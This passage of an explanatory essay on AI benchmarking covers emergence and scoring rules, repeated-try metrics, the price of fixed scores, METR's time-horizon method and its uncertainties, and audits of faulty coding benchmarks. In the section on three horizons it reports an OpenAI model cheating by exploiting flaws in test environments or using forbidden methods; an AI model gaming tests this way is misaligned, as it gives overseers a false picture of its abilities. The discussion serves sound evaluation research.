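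The results from Du and colleagues are better evidence that the improvement is unpredictable than that it is sudden. Performance climbs gradually after the bend, but someone who had seen only the flat part would not have expected the climb. The figure of 2.2 can't serve as a general threshold, since loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern at small scale. When models of different sizes learned to recall and continue earlier sequences, most began to succeed at about the same loss, though in one test the smallest model did so at a slightly higher loss.

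Another possibility is that chance in training decides which models acquire an ability. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and researchers usually train a large model with only one seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition with hundreds of seeds at each size, then tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned a general method and one of models that hadn't.

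Suppose successful models score 90%, failed ones score 5%, and a larger size raises the share of successes from 40% to 60%. The average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size will probably see the jump and miss the gradual change behind it. Models still fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer. Successful models did appear abruptly at three layers, though, and none with fewer layers learned the general method.

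Their experiment with MMLU raises a question about construct validity, because part of the ability that appeared was the ability to answer in the multiple-choice format. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, replaced some of its final weights with random ones, and retrained it on news articles and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the models scored close to 0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because they failed to give answers in the required format. At 10%, the models split into two groups, and above 20%, all of them scored around or above the guessing level.

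Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied the internal workings of Pythia, a public family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. They tested ten models, each trained from a different random seed, at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the correct next number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually a gap of 1,000 steps in a training run of 143,000. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did.

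The rise coincided with changes in attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens a model uses. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the rise into the version of the model from just before it, and recovered most of the improvement. The scoring rule doesn't easily explain this, because the measure was continuous and changing the attention patterns changed the result. But each test used a single prompt, and the rise occurred during the training of one small model. An average over many prompts and seeds could still rise smoothly with model size.

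Abrupt changes can also go in both directions. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switched repeatedly between ways of generalising during training, even when the measure was the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. Performance on ten common datasets was stable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion. A jump in exact match is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside a model, and a smooth curve in another measure doesn't rule out such a change.

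### Tasks where only full success counts

Wei also replied to the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, which argues that people care about exact match for many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit seems unhelpful, and the amount would be arbitrary.

Token edit distance shows how arbitrary a scoring rule can be. If each digit is a token and the right answer is 2000, then 1999 has four wrong digits and 3000 has only one, so token edit distance ranks 3000 higher even though it is off by 1,000 and 1999 is off by 1. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want from the model. A user who needs a correct sum can reasonably use exact match, while a forecaster looking for early signs of progress needs a measure that registers improvement among wrong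 answers.

Partial credit doesn't always smooth the curve either. Wei points to BIG-Bench tasks where several such measures rise sharply at the same model size, and to a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss has a pronounced kink. ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides from Stanford, questions whether the abilities people care about are smooth functions of token probabilities. In a computer program, for example, one wrong token can stop the program from running, while another only changes the name of a variable.

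Wei accepts that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it let researchers predict exact match in larger models, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. More recent results are mixed. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite a 2025 finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of the trends people fit to benchmark results can be extended reliably. They propose a different proxy, which measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution and gives information even when the model can't yet solve the problem.

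Patel and colleagues calculated 80 measures from these predictions and tested combinations of them on 18 models and six difficult benchmarks. They chose each combination using four benchmarks and tried it on the other two. Rankings from the best combinations had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' true order, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text. The best single measure reached only 0.62, even when chosen with full knowledge of the results. Their approach also had about half the error of the alternatives in forecasts from early in training to a point with 18 times as much computing. This partly answers Wei's challenge, but lower average error does not show that the approach can predict when a flat exact-match curve will turn upwards.

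### One success in several tries, or success every time

Exact match requires every token to be right. A tester can apply the same kind of rule to whole attempts, by giving a model k tries at each task and requiring success in all of them. The opposite rule counts the task as solved if any of the k tries succeeds, and researchers often call this pass@k. If a model solves a given task with probability p on each independent try, the two rules give

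any of k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, and all of k = p<sup>k</sup>.

Suppose model E solves each task on half of its tries, while model F always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 50% on a single try.

| Rule | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 50% | 50% |
| Any of 4 tries | 94% | 50% |
| All of 4 tries | 6% | 50% |

Models E and F are the extreme cases. For any mixture of easy and hard tasks that averages 50%, the any-of-4 score lies between 50% and 94%, and the all-of-4 score between 6% and 50%. A tester has to measure success on each task separately, because putting the overall average of 50% into the formulas would give E's figures even if the model were F.

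The gap between the rules widens with more tries. A model with a 1% chance on each try has a 72% chance of at least one success in 128 tries, the number that Li and colleagues allowed for each problem of the AIME mathematics competition. One success is useful when a computer can easily check the answers, as it can with a formal proof, or when an attacker needs only one working exploit. But a model that gets one refund right in 128 tries is no use to a customer. For work without a reliable checker, the all-of-k score is the better guide, and by that score E is much worse than F.

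Neither formula applies if the tries aren't independent. A harness that always picks the model's most likely token may produce the same answer on all four tries, and E would then look like F.

### The price of a fixed score

The required score can also stay fixed while researchers track what it costs to reach. The price of a score δ is the lowest cost at which any available model reaches it:

price of δ = min { cost of running model M on the benchmark : score of M ≥ δ }.

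This has the same form as task complexity, except that the resource is money instead of program length, so the answer again depends on δ. Suppose a buyer can choose between three models in one year and four in the next. The first year's models score 50 for $1, 70 for $10 and 80 for $100, where each dollar figure is the cost of running the model on the benchmark. The next year's models score 50 for $0.50, 72 for $0.80, 80 for $20 and 90 for $100.

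| Required score | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1 | $0.50 | 2 times |
| 70 | $10 | $0.80 | 12.5 times |
| 71 | $100 | $0.80 | 125 times |
| 80 | $100 | $20 | 5 times |
| 90 | No model reaches it | $100 | Undefined |

Raising the required score from 70 to 71 makes the fall in price ten times as large, because no cheap model scored 71 in the first year. The price of running the best model has not changed.

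Estimates of how AI prices change also depend on whether the required score stays fixed or rises with the best available model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined price data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, two organisations that track AI models. They found that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. Over the same period, the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models got bigger and did more reasoning before answering.

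Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes. They restricted the data to open models, to reduce the effect of competition between sellers, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. They attribute the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. If the effects multiply and this figure applies to all models, hardware and market forces account for a further factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3.

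*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests what models know about teaching, shows a much faster fall in price. By June 2025, when the paper appeared, the small open model Qwen 3 8B could almost match the best score of April 2024 at less than 1/400 of the price. Even spread over the full 14 months, that is a fall by a factor of about 170 per year.

Several differences in method could explain much of the gap between 170 and Gundlach and colleagues' 5 to 10. The teaching benchmark uses the price per million input tokens, while Gundlach and colleagues use the price of running the whole test. A model whose price per token is 1/400 as high but that needs 20 times as many tokens is only 20 times cheaper per test. The word "almost" also lowers the required score slightly, which can matter a great deal where one extra point is expensive. The teaching benchmark's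 comparison also starts from the highest-scoring model of its time, when a buyer who wanted that score had no cheaper option. It covers only one pair of models on one benchmark, so its result can't be treated as a typical rate.

Comparing list prices without requiring any score gives a third result. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price per million input tokens fell from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, a 600-fold fall, or about 3.9-fold a year. The median price on its list fell at nearly the same rate between early 2023 and early 2026. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was better on most benchmarks than GPT-4, which cost $30 when it came out in March 2023. For anyone who needed only GPT-4's level of performance, the price per token fell 300-fold in less than two years, or about 20-fold a year.

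A falling price for a given score benefits users only if the score still reflects the same ability. The differences described so far come only from the choice of target. But if developers train small, cheap models on questions like those in a test, the price of reaching the score will fall faster than the price of the ability the test is meant to measure. Prices and scores alone aren't enough to distinguish this Goodhart effect from real gains in efficiency.

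### Scores without natural units

People often use a series of benchmark scores to claim that progress has sped up, that models are halfway to expert level, or that a trend will reach 80% by the end of the year. All three claims go beyond the order of the scores by assuming that each point on the scale represents the same amount of progress.

For most benchmarks, there is no reason to believe that equal gains in score reflect equal gains in ability, because the score depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose a benchmark has 10 easy questions, 80 medium ones and 10 hard ones. A model that improves steadily will seem to surge as it passes through the medium range and then stall. With 40 easy, 20 medium and 40 hard questions, the same model would seem to stall in the middle. On a benchmark of 300 mathematics problems, a jump of 20 percentage points could reflect a broad advance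 in mathematics, or one new technique that solved 60 similar problems.

Changing the scale can reverse a claim about speed. Imagine that a model's scores in four successive years are 20, 40, 60 and 80.

| Scale | Scores | Yearly gains | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original percentage | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 20, 20, 20 | Steady |
| Square of the score | 4, 16, 36, 64 | 12, 20, 28 | Speeding up |
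| Square root of the score | 45, 63, 77, 89 | 19, 14, 12 | Slowing down |

Each scale puts the models in the same order. Without some outside reason to prefer one scale, we can't tell from the data whether progress is speeding up. The dispute over emergence is partly the same problem. Under Schaeffer and colleagues' assumptions, exact match and token accuracy are two scales for the same improvement, which looks abrupt only when measured by exact match.

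Many uses of benchmarks don't need equal units. A buyer who wants to know which of two models is better at coding needs only a ranking, and rescaling the final score doesn't change rankings. Milestones also stay the same, as Hernández-Orallo's tolerances did, if the tester rescales the required score in the same way. The price of reaching a fixed score is a milestone of this kind, measured in dollars, so it doesn't depend on how far apart 60 and 70 are.

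Rankings still depend on the mix of questions, as they did when the weight given to algebra and geometry decided which model came first. Pooling many benchmarks might average out some of these effects, but only if the benchmarks have different faults. If most of them use mostly short questions with answers a computer can check, rising scores on twenty benchmarks are much weaker evidence of general progress than rising scores on twenty independent tests would be.

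Some measures have units that mean something outside the test, such as the money an agent earns, the time a worker saves by using a model, or the hours a task would take a human. Doubling the hours has a definite meaning that doubling a benchmark score lacks. But hours can still be a poor guide to ability if the tasks used to measure them are unlike the work people want done.

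## Difficulty read from success curves, including METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI ability in hours comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR tests a model on many tasks and draws a curve of its success rate against the time people need for each task. The model's time horizon is the task time at which the curve crosses 50%. The same curve gives a much shorter horizon at 80%. METR's method adapts a type of statistical model that psychologists developed for exams.

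### Ability minus difficulty

A pupil's percentage on an exam depends partly on how hard the questions happened to be. Item response models deal with this by estimating the ability of every pupil and the difficulty of every question together. In a common version, a pupil of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its slope, which controls how quickly success rises with ability. With a slope of 1, a pupil whose ability is 2 units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and one who is 2 units below succeeds 12% of the time. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is exactly 50%.

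The 50% threshold is a convention. A tester could also define difficulty as the ability needed to succeed 80% of the time, which is b + 1.39/a. If every question has the same slope, this raises all the difficulties by the same amount and keeps their order. If the slopes differ, the order can change. Suppose question 1 has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 2, while question 2 has a difficulty of −0.5 and a slope of 0.5, perhaps because its wording confuses able pupils too. Question 2 is easier at 50% but harder at 80%, where it requires an ability of 2.27, compared with 0.69 for question 1.

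The numbers on the scale are also partly arbitrary. The predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. The data therefore can't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Treating equal gaps on the scale as equal differences in ability also assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape.

### Scales built from many items

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, applies this approach to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, and Epoch looks for the model abilities that best explain the published scores. Epoch can then compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, provided that other models were run on both. But Epoch still has to choose the zero, the unit and the benchmarks. If most of the benchmarks test mathematics and coding, the index will mostly reflect those skills.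 A model's index value can also shift when Epoch adds other models or benchmarks, because Epoch estimates all the values together.

Researchers also use benchmark indexes to estimate the speed of progress, and these estimates again depend on the choice of scale. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate used Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, and METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. Confidence intervals like this one normally reflect noise in the data, not the choice of scale.

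In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to give each ability a scale that doesn't depend on which other models have taken the test. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, each with levels from 0 to "5 or above". OpenAI's GPT-4o then used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To measure one of a model's abilities, they kept the questions on which no other demand had a higher level, fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level, and took the level where the curve crossed 50% as the model's score.

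Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences on this scale. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times each would push that average below 40%. The success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same, and so would the model's ability.

This is an advantage over a plain average, but the levels come from the wording of the rubrics. Nobody has shown that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. A model with an ability of 4.3 also still fails half the time on tasks at that level. The ratings depend on the rater too, although GPT-4o's agreed well with the consensus of five people (average correlation 0.86).

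### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR replaces the abstract difficulty scale with human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to finish as quickly as they could, with the same instructions as the models. It then took the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For the rest, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

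A model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>).

This is the item response formula with the logarithm of h as the ability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. METR finds the values of h and β that best fit each model's passes and fails. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. When t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For any other success threshold p, the horizon is

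h × (1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>.

METR's formula gives each AI model its own slope, β, whereas exam designers usually give each question its own. Two models can therefore change rank when the threshold changes, as the invented models C and D did. The formula also treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

The horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, though people often take it for the time an AI system can work unsupervised. AI agents usually finish much faster than a person when they succeed. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

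Time is a convenient unit of difficulty, but long tasks aren't always hard. Zhou and colleagues treat the time a person needs as a separate demand, called volume, because ten simple sums take longer than one but don't require better arithmetic. METR tries to exclude such cases by choosing tasks that can't easily be split up. It would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

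### From 50% to 99%

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original task suite, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

These two figures determine the whole curve. The ratio of 27 minutes to 289 minutes is 0.093, and at 80% the formula requires this to equal (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>, so 1/β is 1.71 and β is 0.58. With this slope, each doubling of the length of a task divides the odds of success by 1.5. The horizon at 99% is then

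289 × (1/99)<sup>1.71</sup> = 0.11 minutes,

or about 7 seconds.

This result depends too heavily on the 80% horizon and the shape of the curve to be a measurement of what the model can do reliably. If the 80% horizon had been 40 minutes instead of 27, the same calculation would give 25 seconds. The calculation also assumes that the logistic curve holds up to 99%, and other plausible curves give very different answers.

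In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler curve, with a constant hazard. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

p = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>.

The 80% horizon is h × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.8) for every model, where h is the 50% horizon, or about 0.32h. For Opus 4.5, this formula predicts 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure.

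A Weibull curve generalises Ord's model by letting the hazard rise or fall as the task gets longer. With a falling hazard, it can match both of METR's figures for Opus 4.5 and still disagree with the logistic curve at 99%:

| Success threshold | METR's logistic curve | Constant hazard | Weibull curve through METR's two figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 93 min | 27 min |
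| 90% | 7 min | 44 min | 6 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min | 2.5 seconds |

Ord's constant hazard could still hold within each kind of task, despite the gap at 80%. Suppose that, at every length, an agent has a 50% horizon of 1 hour on half the tasks and 100 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard in each half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon about 44 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then 0.15, instead of the 0.32 that a single constant hazard would give, because as tasks get longer, the agent's success rate falls quickly on the hard ones and slowly on the easy ones.

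METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. Even then, a model with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three tasks in each range. Faulty tasks would also have to be much rarer than 1 in 100. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

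High thresholds are easier to study when a researcher can generate unlimited test items, which METR can't do with eight-hour software projects. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, lists of rules for replacing words in a meaningless text and checked 642,430 replacements by computer. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 if every word in the text needed replacing.

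In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the 50% threshold arbitrary. Commentators were saying at the time that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had outgrown METR's tasks. Marcus replied that AI systems still had plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at 80% or 95%, and that reliability was their main weakness. METR agrees that some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, but it expects horizons at higher thresholds to grow at a similar rate because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

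That reply is weaker than it looks, because METR reads both the 50% and 80% horizons from the same two-parameter curve. If the curve's slope, β, is about the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must grow together. METR acknowledges that they aren't fully independent estimates. Better results on the hardest tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon by flattening the fitted curve.

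### The choice of curve

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty for large values of β that made every curve too flat. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although the models' answers hadn't changed.

Under the logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task, but models sometimes do. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Short-task failures have this effect because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

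METR then compared about ten other ways of drawing the curve, including a Weibull curve and simple moving averages. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also tested how well each method predicted results on one family of tasks from results on the rest, repeating this for each family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model was the most accurate. This is a good argument for using that version, but it would make the 80% horizon redundant, because the 80% horizon would be the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, about 0.19 by METR's figures for Opus 4.6.

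Critics have also asked what an 80% horizon means when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It could be the length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, or on a task picked at random. Suppose tasks of some length come in three equally common kinds, with the easier and harder ones 2 units either side of the average ones on the logistic scale. A model with an 80% chance on the average tasks has a 97% chance on the easier ones and a 35% chance on the harder ones. Its chance on a task picked at random is therefore only 71%, so it reaches 80% in the first sense but not in the second.

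One independent reanalysis gave a leading model an 80% horizon of roughly 110 minutes for average tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, compared with 42 minutes from METR's method. A METR researcher replied that METR's figure is closer to the horizon for random tasks, since its curve pools all tasks of a given length. A statistician who works with METR had also built a model of this type, and its 80% horizons for random tasks were about twice as long as METR's. He thought the difference might come from the tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated, since errors in those estimates look like extra variation in difficulty. Until the two analyses agree, it is hard to trust any 80% horizon to within a factor of two.

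### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

The original suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range in which most of the leading models of 2025 had their horizons. One critic pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 60% of the tasks of one to two hours but had a horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed all the tasks of two to four hours, but there were only six of them. The critic could also recover the growth in horizons from the list of task lengths and the overall percentage of tasks each model solved, without knowing which ones.

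METR wouldn't dispute the last point, because it describes the horizon as a way to convert a benchmark result into a more intuitive unit. Its main reply about the small number of tasks is that the trend matters more than any single figure. The longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even a sizeable error in one model's horizon has little effect on the growth rate over several years. A METR researcher, speaking personally, added that many other curves would produce the same exponential trend. But METR also says the shortage of tasks longer than two hours has become a problem.

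Its revision of January 2026 illustrates how much the choice of tasks matters. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228 instead of 170. It also switched to a different harness, which made less difference. The horizons of models that had already been released moved in both directions:

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, revised suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
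| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

With the new tasks, older models' estimated time horizons fell and newer models' rose, so progress looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty because they were added without strict selection rules. The change in the trend shows that a measure can depend on its target even if nobody games the test.

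The revision raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore easily take three.

At the top of the range, these errors tend to make tasks look longer than they are, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are partly those whose times happen to be too high, just as the top scorers on a benchmark are partly the lucky ones. Strong models then get credit for completing longer tasks than they did. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon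 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR stresses that this result is very uncertain and that the true reduction for leading models could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

Time horizons also depend on who supplies the human completion times. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR's contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR accepts that the best engineers would be faster, which would shorten the horizons. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them would increase the estimated task lengths. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would increase them by about 25%.

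All of this makes the estimate for any one model very uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

With so few long tasks, it is also hard to detect a Goodhart effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop could mean that Anthropic had trained the model on the public tasks, but METR suspects that it mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Nearly all of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is good at elsewhere too. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign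 that the model had memorised the ones responsible for the drop. METR's explanation seems likelier, though only new tasks of the same kind could settle the question.

### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

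| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 131 days, that gap equals about 20 months of progress. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

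Counting cheating as success is the easiest option to reject, because a model that gets around a task hasn't shown that it can do it. Choosing between leaving out the cheating runs and counting them as failures is harder. On Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis, a run in which the model wasn't attempting the task is no evidence about its ability, so the tester should leave it out. But the remaining runs may not be typical. Suppose a model can honestly solve 4 tasks out of 10 and cheats on 5 of the 6 it can't solve. Leaving out the cheating runs gives a success rate of 4 out of 5, or 80%, while counting them as failures gives the correct 40%. If the model instead cheats on half of each group, leaving them out gives 2 out of 5, which is correct, while counting them as failures gives only 20%. The right rule therefore depends on why the model cheats, which testers can't learn from pass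 and fail marks.

In this case, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, and so hadn't reached the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

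The cheating is a Goodhart effect if training rewarded the model for passing automatic tests by any available means. The range from 11 to 270 hours is a separate problem that comes from the choice of scoring rule. METR would have to choose a rule even if it knew exactly how the model had learned to cheat.

### Work that is hard to mark

Even a precise horizon on METR's tasks would not establish how well those tasks represent other work. Witkin lists several differences between the two that METR has acknowledged. A computer can mark every METR task, none involves working with or against other agents, and few punish mistakes or require careful use of limited resources. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automated tests check it.

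The horizon also varies greatly between fields. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require seeing and using a computer screen. On one OpenAI benchmark of paid programming jobs, a job's price had no relation to how often a model succeeded, even though higher-priced jobs should usually take more hours of work. METR says it still doesn't know why.

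In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such horizons with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. He argues that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that a model can handle. He finds that, at an 80% success threshold, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. This is useful evidence about a different set of tasks, but the two growth rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks employees choose to give a model may change as it improves, while METR's suite is fixed.

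By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. It published new results on 20 November, including *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers models' ability to help with AI research. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports second-hand, from The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures come from a suite with longer tasks, so the change of suite may explain some of the difference from earlier results, as it did in January.

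The update includes tasks that call for judgement, which a program can't easily mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. If a design must be useful to pass, every model gets zero, and a design that needed one more correction scores the same as a worthless one, as happens with exact match on long answers.

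## Audits of faulty tests, test set-ups and leaked questions

Most benchmarks avoid relying on human judgement by having a program mark the answers, but the program can be wrong too. In 2026, OpenAI and Epoch AI reviewed three well-known benchmarks, two in programming and one in mathematics, and found faults in about a sixth to two-fifths of the items.

### Software tests that reject good repairs

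SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that OpenAI selected from the larger SWE-bench in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each candidate, and OpenAI dropped those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether limits of the models or flaws in the problems explained the slow progress.

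The auditors examined the 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. A problem counted as faulty if its tests or description made it extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for a very able model or person. The auditors found 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) to be faulty.

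In 49 of the 82, the tests require some detail of the repair that the description doesn't mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for extra features. In one of these, the original change fixed three bugs but the description covers only one, and models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 have assorted faults.

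The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed. For the whole benchmark, the audit gives a minimum of 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The audit would also miss most tests that are loose enough to pass a bad repair, because most of those would be among the 362 problems that o3 solved and the auditors did not examine, so it mainly finds reasons to raise scores. OpenAI, which sells some of the ranked models, reports no independent check of its percentage, but the problems and their tests are public, so anyone can examine the examples.

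OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro problems. The audit relied on Anthropic's Claude to analyse the tests. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. One problem requires that users be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one, so neither checks this requirement. Another problem's tests contained a bug inherited from the project, so only an incorrect fix could pass them. A commenter who had audited the full set estimated that 15–24% of the problems were unsolvable.

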